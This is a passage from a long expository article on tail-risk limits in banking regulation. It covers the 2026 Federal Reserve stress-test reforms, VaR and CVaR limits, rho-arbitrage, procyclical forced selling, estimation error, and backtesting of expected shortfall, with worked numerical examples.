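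The stress-test changes are further along than the American Basel rules. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final rules to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. The board approved them by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline) gives the details. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Banks with large trading portfolios will face two global market shocks a year instead of one, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the buffer will depend on the average of the two latest annual results.

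The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year volatility of requirements without materially altering their total. Averaging two years' results would by itself halve the volatility if results varied independently from year to year, because each annual change in the average is half the difference between two results. Averaging also makes requirements respond more slowly to changes in risk. If a bank's result rises permanently from 3% to 5% because it has taken on more risk, its buffer rises to 4% in the first year and reaches 5% only in the second.

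Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, argued that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes a more basic objection from Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official. Appel would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Public scenarios and models give banks a fairer chance to correct mistakes, one of the aims of a 2024 lawsuit by industry groups, but they also make it easier for a bank to arrange its business around the test.

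### Which activities the calibration makes viable

Looser requirements for lending would let a bank lend more with the same capital. Under the March proposals, the risk weight on ordinary corporate loans at most smaller banks would fall from 100% to 95%. With $100 million of capital, a bank that must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets could then support about $1,053 million of these loans instead of $1,000 million. Some loans that earned slightly too little to cover their cost of capital would become worthwhile.

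Mortgages with a large deposit would benefit as well. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains, in the firm's companion memo on retail banking, that risk weights would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value, replacing a flat 50% for most first mortgages. Aiken and colleagues hope that lower requirements will bring back some of the lending that has moved to non-banks over the past decade, but acknowledge that the reductions could also make the affected banks less resilient.

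Stricter rules would most affect positions that take a long time to sell or that have rare, severe losses. A desk trading high-yield bonds needs a much higher profit per unit of ten-day risk than one trading the shares of large companies. An options strategy that earns a small premium in most months and loses heavily in a crash can look safe under a 99% VaR but require a lot of capital under expected shortfall. Advisory work and corporate treasury services would also face higher requirements, because of a new charge for operational risk, which covers losses from failures such as fraud and system breakdowns. Simpson Thacher puts the increase for this group of services at 33.5%.

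Banks can use the capital that a looser limit frees for purposes other than lending. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* lists share buybacks and acquisitions among them. After the 2026 stress test, large banks raised their dividends and buybacks above the previous record, set in 2019, according to the same Chinese report.

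## Can someone obey a tail limit and still take catastrophic risks?

A cautious investor who obeys a VaR limit can lose more in a crash than an equally cautious investor with no limit. A CVaR limit removes this effect for cautious investors, but it can fail completely to restrain a trader who does not bear the largest losses. Even when every firm obeys its limit in good faith, the limits can deepen a crash by making the firms sell at the same time.

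### Insuring the cheap cases

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) derives how a risk-averse investor behaves under a VaR limit. The investor must keep wealth above a floor at a fixed date with probability at least β, and can buy or sell protection against any market outcome. Protection against a crash costs more, per unit of probability, than protection against a mild downturn, because people value money most in a crash. The limit restricts the probability of ending below the floor but not the size of the shortfall. The investor therefore leaves the worst crashes uninsured, up to a total probability of 1 − β, because they are the most expensive to insure.

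Suppose an unrestricted portfolio has 100 equally likely outcomes and loses 15 in each of four mild downturns and 30 in one crash. The limit allows a loss above 10 in only one outcome. A contract that pays 1 in a particular downturn costs 0.012, and one that pays 1 in the crash costs 0.03. Capping the loss at 10 in all four downturns costs about 0.25, while capping it in the crash and three downturns costs about 0.84. The investor meets the limit by buying the cheaper protection, which must be paid for in every outcome, so the loss in the crash rises from 30 to about 30.25.

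The general solution has the same shape. The investor behaves much like an unrestricted one in good markets, ends with exactly the floor in middling markets, and has no protection in the worst markets. The uninsured outcomes have a total probability of exactly 1 − β and are the same whatever the investor's wealth or attitude to risk. If the market falls close to the edge of the uninsured range before the date, the investor holds more shares than an unrestricted investor would, gambling on getting back to the floor.

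In Basak and Shapiro's numerical cases, losses in the worst outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger with the limit than without it.

They propose capping the expected size of the shortfall instead. Their measure values the amount by which wealth falls below the floor in each outcome at today's price of money in that outcome, then adds up the results. This is like the cap on mean overshoot that can stand in for a CVaR limit, but with extra weight on outcomes in which money is expensive. Dropping the extra weight changes their figures only slightly. Under this cap the investor buys partial protection against the worst outcomes. Compared with an unrestricted investor, this investor loses less in those outcomes and never holds a larger share of wealth in stocks.

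Compared with a VaR limit, an expected-loss cap reduces the worst losses much more in some cases than in others. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a standard form of moderate risk aversion, losses in the worst outcomes over three months were 1.92 times as large under a 95% VaR limit as under an expected-loss cap of 1% of initial wealth. Over a year, the ratio was 4.96. For a more risk-averse investor over three months, it was 1.01 because the cap did not bind. The highest reported ratio is about 16.

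Both limits here apply once, at the final date. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) cites work by Cuoco, He and Isaenko in which the firm recalculates VaR as the market moves. The limit then need not have the perverse effect. The paper's own model adds sudden jumps in share prices. With these jumps, the VaR-limited investor does worse than an unrestricted one in fewer of the bad outcomes.

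Basak and Shapiro also modelled a market in which one investor has a VaR limit and another has none. In their model, the limit makes share prices more volatile when the market falls and less volatile when it rises. Volatility increases in falling markets because the investor with the limit has a heavy demand for shares near the edge of the uninsured range.

### Traders who do not bear the largest losses

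The investor in that model dislikes large losses more than small ones, but many people who take risks for a living have less reason to. Under limited liability, a trader who ruins a bank loses a job and a reputation, and the bank's shareholders lose what they invested, but neither has to cover the remaining losses.

Suppose a trader receives 10% of any profit and nothing when the desk loses money. A position gains $1 million with probability 99% and loses $200 million with probability 1%. The bank's loss averages about $1 million, while the trader's bonus averages $99,000.

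Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, describe such people with an S-shaped utility function, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If the pain of losing x is 2√x, losing 10,000 hurts only ten times as much as losing 100. Someone with this utility would much rather face a 1% chance of losing 10,000 than lose 100 for certain. This preference can be rational even for a trader who values money in the ordinary way, because the trader's own pay may have exactly this shape.

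Their main result is that, in many standard market models, an expected-shortfall limit does not lower the best expected utility within such a trader's reach. The trader approaches that utility by taking positions that almost always gain a fixed amount but very rarely lose an enormous amount.

### A position with no measured risk

Three years later, Armstrong and Brigo (2020) showed in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* that a limit can fail like this only if the market contains what they call a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ (rho) is the tail measure. This is a position that costs nothing, has a tail measure of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, which can never lose money, a ρ-arbitrage can lose a great deal.

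It may seem odd that a position with a possible loss could have a CVaR of zero. But CVaR averages over the whole tail, and gains in one part of the tail can cancel losses in another. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1%, and buyers will pay 10 for a contract that pays them 50 if it happens. The seller puts up no money, gains 10 in 99% of cases and loses 40 in the other 1%. With β = 95%, the tail consists of the disaster and another 4% of cases in which the seller gains 10, so

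CVaR = (0.01 × 40 − 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 0.

Buyers who pay 10 for a payment of 50 are treating the disaster as 20% likely, twenty times its true probability. Twenty is also 1 / (1 − β), the largest factor by which the adversary in the dual form of CVaR may multiply a probability. At that price, the premium covers the measured risk in full. Armstrong and Brigo prove the general result for a complete market, one in which people can trade a contract on any outcome. Ignoring interest, a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR exists exactly when some possible outcomes cost at least 1 / (1 − β) times their probability.

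### Why lowering the limit does not help

Once one such position exists, the trader can multiply it. Let Y be any portfolio the trader already holds, X the position with no measured risk, and λ the number of units of X that the trader adds. Then

CVaR(Y + λX) ≤ CVaR(Y) + λ × CVaR(X) ≤ CVaR(Y).

The first step follows from subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and the second holds because the CVaR of X is zero or less. Adding any number of units of X therefore never raises measured risk, and it costs the trader nothing.

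A trader who sells 1,000 of the disaster contracts gains 10,000 or loses 40,000, while one who sells a million gains 10 million or loses 40 million. Both positions have a CVaR of zero, so a planner who cuts the limit ω from 100 to 10 or to 0 rules out neither. A trader paid a share of profits earns more from every extra contract.

Raising β to 96% caps this trade. The CVaR is then 2.5 per contract, so a limit of 100 allows at most 40 contracts. But the market may also have contracts on a rarer disaster, priced higher relative to its probability, and the trader can switch to those.

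Armstrong and Brigo also prove the converse. If the market contains no ρ-arbitrage, a coherent limit restrains even their worst-case trader, who cares only about the average size of gains and ignores losses. Whenever a CVaR limit fails, a VaR limit with the same β and ω also fails, because the VaR limit is never stricter.

### How realistic are such positions?

If all assets have normally distributed returns, the answer depends on the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above the risk-free rate per unit of standard deviation. A trader who borrows to buy a portfolio with expected excess return μ and standard deviation σ has a 99% CVaR of 2.665σ − μ. This is zero or less only if the Sharpe ratio is at least 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less. Basak and Shapiro's examples use an annual ratio of 0.4.

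An expected-shortfall limit stops working at a lower Sharpe ratio when the tail is wider. Herdegen and Khan (2021), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, calculate that if the best Sharpe ratio in a market is 2.5, the limit stops working once the tail is wider than about 1.6% of cases. The Basel tail of 2.5% would therefore be too wide. But a ratio of 2.5 is very high, so the problem is mostly theoretical with normal returns and no options.

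Options let a trader sell protection against one chosen range of outcomes. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard starting point for pricing options, share prices move continuously with constant volatility and the market is complete. If the expected return on shares differs from the risk-free rate, the price of a dollar paid only in a given outcome, divided by that outcome's probability, has no upper bound. A ρ-arbitrage therefore exists at every confidence level below 100%.

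That result depends on extremely rare events. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 over one year and β = 95%, the trader has to sell protection against a movement of about 7.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of roughly two in 100 trillion. To gain one dollar, the trader would have to risk more than two trillion. No buyer would believe the trader's promise to pay that much. Risk managers also shouldn't trust a normal distribution that far into the tail.

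Armstrong and Brigo therefore used real bid and ask prices for exchange-traded S&P 500 options expiring on 22 March, taken on each day of the week beginning 10 February 2014. For a given model of where the index would end up, they ran a linear programme to search for a portfolio with no cost and negative expected shortfall. They narrowed the tail until no such portfolio remained.

The first model was a GARCH model, in which volatility responds to recent returns, fitted to past data and simulated a million times. The narrowest tail that still admitted a ρ-arbitrage ranged from under 0.01% to 0.39% of cases. The second model was a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to the option prices, and it gave a figure below 0.01% on all five days. Under either model, a limit on the worst 1% or 2.5% of cases would not have restrained the trader.

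One might put little weight on the exact figures, because the paper reports that on 11 February two runs of the same GARCH model gave 0.29% and less than 0.01%.

Simulation error of that size makes the threshold unreliable. The choice of model matters even more, because a portfolio can have zero measured risk under the risk manager's probabilities and still be risky under others. A trader who knows the bank's model can look for disasters whose probability it underestimates.

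The argument also assumes that traders can buy and sell any quantity at fixed prices. The S&P 500 test allows for the gap between bid and ask prices, but not for prices falling as a trader keeps selling. In practice, a trader would run out of buyers or collateral, so the position could not grow forever. But these obstacles, rather than the tail limit, would then cap the position, and they may do so only after it has grown large enough to ruin the bank.

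### Rechecking the limit throughout

Banks recalculate their risk at least daily, whereas the limits so far apply once, to the final outcome. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, asked whether rechecking restrains a trader with S-shaped utility. Their trader can hold one share and a risk-free bond. At every moment the risk manager calculates the CVaR of the loss over the next period of length Δ, assuming that the position stays the same. With an interest rate of zero, the CVaR of a long position is

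position × (mσ√Δ − μΔ),

where m is 2.665 at the 99% level. If the bracket is positive, the limit caps the position at ω divided by the bracket. If it is negative, the trader can buy without limit.

The limit therefore works only if the Sharpe ratio is below m / √Δ. This condition does not contain ω, so lowering the risk limit cannot fix a rule that fails it, but shortening the period or raising the confidence level can. In the paper's numerical example, the share has an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 25% a year, and the manager looks 30 trading days ahead. The Sharpe ratio is 0.6, well below the threshold of about 7.7, so the rule works. With ω equal to the trader's initial capital, the trader can hold shares worth up to 4.7 times that capital, and halving ω halves this cap.

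The cap works because a trader can reproduce a rare, enormous loss by trading shares only if they take huge positions as the disaster approaches. It does not change what the trader wants, so in the example the trader still takes the largest permitted position after losses. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated that a risk-averse manager would prefer no trading at all once ω exceeds about 1.3 times the initial capital.

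If the trader can also buy and sell derivatives at Black-Scholes prices, rechecking the limit fails again. The trader picks a derivative that comfortably satisfies the limit today and whose losses occur only in a very unlikely event. If the market moves towards that event and measured risk rises, the trader exchanges the derivative for another whose losses occur only in an event further from the current market. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can keep this up until the final date with finitely many exchanges. For derivatives desks, they suggest stress tests or limits based on utility.

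### Limits that grow faster than the position

A CVaR limit does not prevent someone from scaling up a position with zero CVaR, because CVaR grows in proportion to the position's size and so stays at zero. A measure that penalises large losses more than proportionally does not have this weakness.

One candidate is a limit on the risk manager's own expected utility. Armstrong and Brigo study utility functions in which the harm from a loss grows as a power of the loss greater than one, such as its square. They prove that, in a market with finitely many assets at fixed prices, such a limit fails only if the market contains a true arbitrage. For one disaster contract, the expected squared loss is 0.01 × 40² = 16, and for λ contracts it is 16λ². A cap of 1,600 allows ten contracts and a cap of 400 allows five, so tightening this limit does reduce the permitted position.

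Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, keep closer to expected shortfall. They require that any position with a possible loss have a positive measured risk once someone multiplies it by a large enough number, a property they call strong sensitivity to large losses. Their proposed measure, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, is the largest value over all confidence levels of

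CVaR at level β − b × β / (1 − β),

where b is a positive number that the regulator chooses. A smaller b makes the measure stricter. Keeping it at or below zero amounts to setting a separate CVaR limit at every confidence level. With b = 10, these limits are 90 at the 90% level, 190 at 95% and 990 at 99%.

| Contracts sold | Loss in the disaster | CVaR at 95% | Expected squared loss | Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall (b = 10) |
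|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 16 | −9.5 |
| 10 | 400 | 0 | 1,600 | −95 |
| 20 | 800 | 0 | 6,400 | −190 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0 | 160,000 | 3,010 |

Under a limit of zero, the trader can sell at most 24 contracts. The measure still allows very large losses if they are very unlikely. With b = 10, it allows a loss of nearly 10 million from a disaster with a probability of one in a million.

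### Splitting positions to lower measured risk

A measure that grows faster than the position gives firms a reason to split up. A firm that sells 40 disaster contracts scores 610 on the new measure, while two affiliates that sell 20 each both score −190. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a business to escape a rule without reducing its risk. Herdegen and Khan describe Ruodu Wang's definition, which measures regulatory arbitrage by how much splitting a position can lower the total measured risk. The reduction can be large for VaR, as with the two independent projects like policy C, but it is always zero for CVaR.

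Firms can therefore get around a proportional measure by multiplying their positions, and around one that grows faster than position size by splitting into affiliates. Herdegen and Khan also prove that a proportional measure prevents the multiplication problem in every arbitrage-free market only if it is as strict as a limit on the largest possible loss. Artzner and colleagues had defended subadditivity partly on the ground that firms should not gain by breaking up. Armstrong and Brigo reply that this argument is somewhat weaker since the financial crisis, and that large institutions should face stricter limits as they grow. Splitting is also easier to police than multiplication, because a supervisor can add together affiliates with the same owner but cannot easily see a disaster that the risk model leaves out.

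### Many firms under the same limit

A bank that doesn't want to gamble has capital of 10 and assets of 100. The CVaR of the assets is 10% of their value, which equals the bank's capital, so the bank is exactly at its limit. The assets then fall by 2%, and the bank's estimate of their CVaR rises to 12.5% because the market has become more volatile. Capital is now 8, which supports assets of only 64, so the bank has to sell 34 of the 98 it holds.

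One bank could probably sell that much without affecting the price, but if many banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they all have to sell at once. Suppose their sales cut the value of the bank's remaining assets by another 3% and push the estimated CVaR to 15%. The bank's capital falls to about 6.1, which supports assets of about 40, so it must sell about another 21. Each sale is prudent for the bank making it, but together the sales cause the volatility that forces banks to sell to stay within their limits.

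Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand modelled this feedback in *The Impact of Risk Regulation on Price Dynamics* (2004). When a VaR limit binds, traders act as if they had become more risk-averse, even if their preferences have not changed. In the model, regulation can make a fall in prices deeper and longer.

Adrian and Shin looked for the pattern in the accounts of large American financial firms in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014). VaR per dollar of assets rose sharply in the financial crisis, but VaR relative to the firms' equity was much steadier, because the firms cut their assets relative to equity. We would expect this from firms managing to a VaR limit, but it does not show that regulation was the cause. Adrian and Shin explain the behaviour as the outcome of a bargain between firms and their lenders, so repealing a rule would not necessarily end it.

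The Japanese government bond market had an episode of this kind in 2003. The ten-year yield rose from a little over 0.4% in June to about 1.6% in early September, enough to cut the price of a ten-year bond by roughly a tenth. Japanese banks held large amounts of these bonds, and many used VaR limits based on recent prices. As volatility rose, the limits forced them to sell, and market participants came to call the episode the "VaR shock". The limits were only one cause, since hopes of economic recovery also pushed yields up and American yields rose steeply the same summer.

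Theoretical results are mixed. In *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg changed Basak and Shapiro's model so that investors do not all drop their VaR limits at once on a known date. In most cases the limits then reduced market volatility and made severe falls less likely. But the left tail became heavier in some cases, typically when investors consumed a large share of their wealth or when the limit was loose. Investors subject to the limits still gambled in very bad markets.

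The danger to the market also depends on when the limit applies. An investor near the floor buys shares in the hope of recovery if the limit applies only at a final date, but has to sell if the firm rechecks the limit every day. Daily rechecking protects better against one reckless trader, but it also makes many careful traders sell at the same time.

### Limits on the whole system

A supervisor who looks at banks one at a time can miss how their losses combine. Suppose each of ten banks loses 100 in 1% of cases, so each has a 99% CVaR of 100. If they all lose in the same cases, the banking system has a 99% CVaR of 1,000. If no two ever lose in the same case, the system loses 100 in 10% of cases and its 99% CVaR is 100. Both systems meet the same limits on individual banks, but only the second meets a CVaR limit of 500 for the whole system.

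To enforce a system-wide limit, a supervisor has to divide it among the banks. One method charges each bank for its mean loss in the system's worst cases. These mean losses add up to the system's CVaR. In the example, they are 100 per bank when the losses coincide and 10 per bank on average when they do not. A bank can lower its charge by holding assets that do well when other banks are in trouble. But it cannot check its compliance without knowing what the others hold, and the supervisor needs a joint model of losses at all the banks and at funds and other firms outside its authority.

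Supervisors can also reduce forced sales by making limits less sensitive to recent volatility. If the bank with capital of 10 had used the crisis figure of 12.5% from the start, which is roughly what Basel does by calibrating to a stressed year, it would have held assets of 80. After the 2% fall it would have had to sell about 11 instead of 34. If the supervisor had also required a buffer, so that capital of 10 could support a CVaR of only 8, the bank would have held 64. The supervisor could then have released the buffer after the fall, and the bank would not have had to sell anything. However, the bank would be about a third smaller in calm times, and the supervisor would have to be willing to loosen a limit in the middle of a crisis.

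## Can the tail be estimated well enough to enforce a limit?

Nobody observes a policy's true loss distribution, so planners and supervisors have to apply a tail limit to an estimate. Few observations fall in the tail. Out of 1,000 observations, 50 are in the tail at a confidence level of 95%, 10 at 99% and one at 99.9%. Many risk managers have only 250 or 500 daily observations, according to *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Dowd and Cotter, 2007). With 250, the 95% tail contains 12.5 observations (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2011, *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*). Adding older data may not help, because markets change.

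Policy D from the earlier examples loses 400 with probability 0.5% and nothing otherwise, so its 95% CVaR is 40. The worst 5% of a 250-day record is 12.5 days, so each loss of 400 adds 400 / 12.5 = 32 to the estimate.

| Losses of 400 in 250 days | Probability | Estimated CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 35.9% | 32 |
| 2 | 22.4% | 64 |
| 3 or more | 13.1% | 96 or more |

D should be inadmissible under a limit of 35, but it passes in 64% of such records, 44% of records with 1,000 observations, and about 18% of those with 10,000.

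Raising the confidence level β makes a limit harder to check. If a policy loses either 400 or nothing, and the planner has seen no losses in n observations, the planner can be 95% confident that the probability of a loss is below about 3/n. To show that CVaR is at most 35, the planner needs about 690 loss-free observations at β = 95%, 3,400 at 99% and 34,000 at 99.9%. Learning systems that estimate their tails from trial runs face the same shortage of data.

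### Errors in VaR and CVaR

In *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk*, Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that CVaR needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. They simulated 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations each and compared the spread of the estimates relative to their mean. Sarykalin and colleagues report two of their cases. The two measures had similar errors for options already close to paying out, where losses were nearly normal, but CVaR's error was much larger for options that pay out only after a large price movement, where the tail was fat. Likewise, in portfolios of 1,000 loans, CVaR did worse when defaults were rare or tended to occur together.

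Sarykalin and colleagues' objection to using the same confidence level for both measures applies here too. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, also compare 97.5% CVaR with 99% VaR, the new and old Basel measures. They assume that the probability of a loss above x falls roughly like x to the power −a, where a smaller tail index a means a fatter tail. For large samples and a above 2, the variance of CVaR's relative error divided by that of VaR's is

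- 2(a − 1) / (a − 2) at the same confidence level,
- 4(a − 1) / (5(a − 2)) for 97.5% CVaR against 99% VaR.

American shares had an average tail index of 3.31, for which the ratios are about 3.5 and 1.4. The objection therefore accounts for most, but not all, of VaR's advantage. The two Basel measures are equally precise at a tail index of 6, which none of the shares reached.

Both measures are imprecise in samples of ordinary size. Danielsson and Zhou resampled blocks of daily returns on American shares from 1926 to 2014. The table gives the average range containing 99% of the resampled estimates, as multiples of the original estimate.

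| Daily observations | VaR at 99% | CVaR at 99% | CVaR at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.65–1.49 | 0.63–1.28 | 0.74–1.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.74–1.35 | 0.69–1.35 | 0.80–1.24 |
| 5,000 | 0.84–1.20 | 0.80–1.24 | 0.87–1.15 |

CVaR's narrower range at 300 days is not reassuring, because the 99% tail of that sample contains only three days and resampling cannot produce a daily loss larger than any on record.

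The usual estimate of CVaR, the average of the worst observed losses, is especially unreliable when tails are fat. Bartl and Eckstein propose a more stable estimate in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024, revised February 2026). They divide the data into blocks and calculate CVaR in each. If the estimate from the full sample lies outside a middle range of the block estimates, they move it to the nearest end of that range. They prove that large errors become exponentially less likely as the sample grows, if the estimation variance is finite and VaR changes smoothly around the chosen confidence level.

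In 13,637 of a million simulated samples, each with 3,250 fat-tailed losses, the usual estimate of 90% CVaR was off by more than 1. The new estimate was off by that much in 1,568 samples. The usual estimate was sometimes more than ten times the true value, while the new one was never more than 45% off.

But a method that resists outliers can also discard evidence of a real disaster. In that simulation, Bartl and Eckstein used blocks of 250 observations and a range from the 50th to the 60th percentile of the block estimates. With those settings, D's 95% CVaR estimate settles at 32 as the record grows, because both percentiles fall among the blocks with exactly one loss. D would then pass a limit of 35 permanently. Larger blocks reduce this error, but a given record contains fewer of them.

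### A margin for error

A planner who wants to be reasonably sure that the true CVaR meets the limit can require the estimate to be well below it. Kaji and Kang (2020), in *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error*, derive such a margin from a confidence bound. To control the worst 5% of cases, the planner might estimate the tail measure for the worst 4% and take an upper bound that the true value has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. For VaR, the probability of a loss above this bound is then at most 5%, even with estimation error. Kaji and Kang extend the argument to CVaR.

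Kaji and Kang applied the method to two bank shares and an index fund, using 293 observations. The bounds on 95% CVaR were up to 70% above the direct estimates. If a planner needs a margin of 70%, a limit of 35 admits only policies with an estimated CVaR of at most about 20.6. The limit had already excluded some policies, and the margin also excludes Policy C, whose true CVaR is 32, even if its estimate is exactly right. Only A and B remain. Kaji and Kang recommend doubling the estimate when nobody can quantify its precision.

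A percentage margin does not help if the record contains no losses, because 170% of zero is zero. D would therefore still pass in 29% of 250-day records. To exclude D, the planner needs a bound on the probability of unseen losses and some idea of their size.

El Karoui and colleagues instead cap the estimated variances of the CVaR and mean-return estimates. This excludes portfolios with very noisy estimates, including some whose true CVaR may be low. In simulations, the selected portfolios were on average closer to the best attainable combinations of return and CVaR and varied less from sample to sample.

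### Selection error

Choosing among many policies adds another error, because policies whose risk is underestimated are more likely to pass. Suppose a planner tests 100 policies like D, each with its own independent 250-day record. The average estimate over all 100 is close to the true value of 40. About 64 policies pass a limit of 35, and their average estimate is only 17.8, less than half the true value.

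Testing the selected policies on new data removes this bias, but about 41 of the 100 would also pass a second 250-day test. Kaji and Kang warn that a confidence bound is no longer valid if someone calculates several and picks the smallest. A planner who wants to be 95% confident that all 100 bounds hold can allow each a 0.05% chance of error. For a policy that might lose 400, this raises the number of loss-free observations needed from about 690 to 1,700.

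The error can be larger when a computer searches through infinitely many portfolios. In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009 working paper; journal version *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization*, 2011), Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn simulated an investor dividing money among five share indices to minimise estimated 99% CVaR. They then calculated the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio. The table gives the ranges over 50 simulations with normally distributed returns.

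| Months of data | Estimated CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.65–3.80% | 4.65–7.23% |
| 200 | 3.14–4.94% | 4.66–6.57% |
| 400 | 3.77–4.97% | 4.64–5.62% |

The lowest attainable CVaR was about 4.6%, so no portfolio could meet a limit of 4%. Yet with 50 months of data, that limit would have looked attainable in all 50 simulations. Estimates for randomly chosen portfolios were also slightly low, but optimisation made the underestimate worse.

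Lim and colleagues also simulated a market with a 5% chance each month of a shock that hit all five indices together, with losses drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. With 50 months of data, the estimates ranged from 2.55% to 6.87%, while the true values ranged from 10.43% to 27.58%.

Minimising variance worked better than minimising CVaR when returns were normal, because the two then give nearly the same portfolio and variance is easier to estimate. After 50 months of normal returns, the true CVaR of the minimum-variance portfolios was between 4.65% and 5.60%. In the market with fat-tailed shocks, however, minimising CVaR gave more reliable portfolios once the investor had 400 months of data.

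### Too few observations per asset

With too little data, the search may have no finite solution. Suppose one share happened to return at least 1 more than another in every month on record. An investor who bought λ units of the first and sold λ units of the second short would have gained at least λ in each of those months, so the estimated CVaR is at most −λ. Increasing λ therefore seems to reduce risk without limit. This is a ρ-arbitrage that exists only in the sample and may vanish the next month.

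*On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard) calculates when minimising estimated CVaR has no finite solution, for large portfolios with independent, normally distributed returns. At confidence levels of about 90% or more, a finite solution exists only if there are at least about two observations per asset, so a portfolio of 100 shares needs more than 200. For smaller portfolios the threshold is less sharp, and an unlucky sample can have no solution even with more data. A lower confidence level requires more observations, because the average then includes more ordinary months in which apparent gains can offset losses.

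These results assume unlimited short selling. Banning it guarantees a finite solution, but the portfolio can still change greatly from one sample to the next.

Two observations per asset are far too few for a good portfolio. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates how many observations per asset are needed to keep the chosen portfolio's true CVaR within a given percentage of the lowest attainable value. The last column applies if the investor knows that returns are normally distributed and estimates only the mean and variance.

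| Excess CVaR | β = 90% | β = 95% | β = 97.5% | β = 97.5%, known to be normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 47 | 72 | 13 |
| 10% | 17 | 24 | 35 | 7 |
| 25% | 7 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

At the 97.5% level, an investor choosing among 100 stocks needs 7,200 observations, or almost 29 years of daily data, to keep the excess to 5%. Caccioli and colleagues expect investors in real markets to need more, because real returns have fatter tails. Investors can't detect a shortage of data from the estimate itself, because as the number of observations per asset falls towards the threshold, estimated CVaR approaches zero while the true CVaR of the chosen portfolio grows without bound.

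### Backtesting and elicitability

The Basel backtest of VaR, which counts exceptions, is weak in small samples. Danielsson and Zhou calculate that, with 1,000 observations, a 99% VaR estimate within the normal range of sampling error may be exceeded 1.62% of the time instead of 1%. They conclude that banks can easily understate VaR on purpose without breaking the Basel rules. CVaR is harder to manipulate but harder to backtest, because the supervisor has to compare a predicted average with an estimated one.

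A supervisor who wants to rank competing CVaR forecasts faces a separate difficulty. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best average score, in the long run, to a forecaster who reports its true value. Squared error does this for the mean, and a suitable rule exists for VaR. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that none exists for CVaR alone.

Policies B and F from the earlier lottery example show why. Each has a 95% CVaR of 10, so if a scoring rule for CVaR existed, a forecast of 10 would have the best average score for both. Any forecast's average score for an even lottery between them is the mean of its average scores for B and F, so 10 would also be the best forecast for the lottery, even though the lottery's CVaR is 12.5.

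The contradiction disappears if the forecaster must report VaR as well, because B has a VaR of 10 and F a VaR of 0. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that the pair is elicitable. When CVaR is positive, one suitable score for a VaR forecast v and a CVaR forecast e is

(v + max(L − v, 0) / (1 − β)) / e + ln e,

where lower scores are better. The average of the expression in the outer brackets is the total in the minimisation formula for CVaR. It is smallest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals the true CVaR. The average score becomes CVaR / e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals CVaR. For D, with v = 0, a forecast of 20 scores 5.00 on average, the correct forecast of 40 scores 4.69, and a forecast of 80 scores 4.88.

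A supervisor can test one bank's CVaR forecasts even though CVaR has no separate score. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely made this point in 2014 and proposed three tests. The first compares the average loss on days when losses exceeded VaR with the CVaR forecast. The second divides the total loss on those days by the total that the forecasts imply, so it also reflects how many such days there were. The third checks where each day's loss fell in the bank's full predicted distribution.

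Suppose a desk forecasts a 97.5% CVaR of 10 every day for 250 days. The forecast implies 6.25 days above VaR, with losses totaling 62.5. The desk has nine such days, with losses averaging 12 and totaling 108. The first test statistic is 12 / 10 − 1 = 0.2, and the second is 108 / 62.5 − 1, or about 0.73. Acerbi and Székely found that, for a wide range of distributions, a value of about 0.7 for the second statistic is enough to reject a forecast at the 5% significance level. The desk narrowly fails this test, although its nine exceptions are far below the 30 that the Basel desk test allows at 97.5%.

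A desk can fail the second test because its VaR forecast is wrong, even if its CVaR forecast is right. Acerbi and Székely later proposed a test based on the minimisation formula, in which an error in VaR has little effect and can only make the CVaR forecast look too low. But no backtest can detect that a model omits a loss until that loss occurs. If a bank's model omits D's loss, there is a 29% chance that 250 days will pass without any evidence of the mistake.

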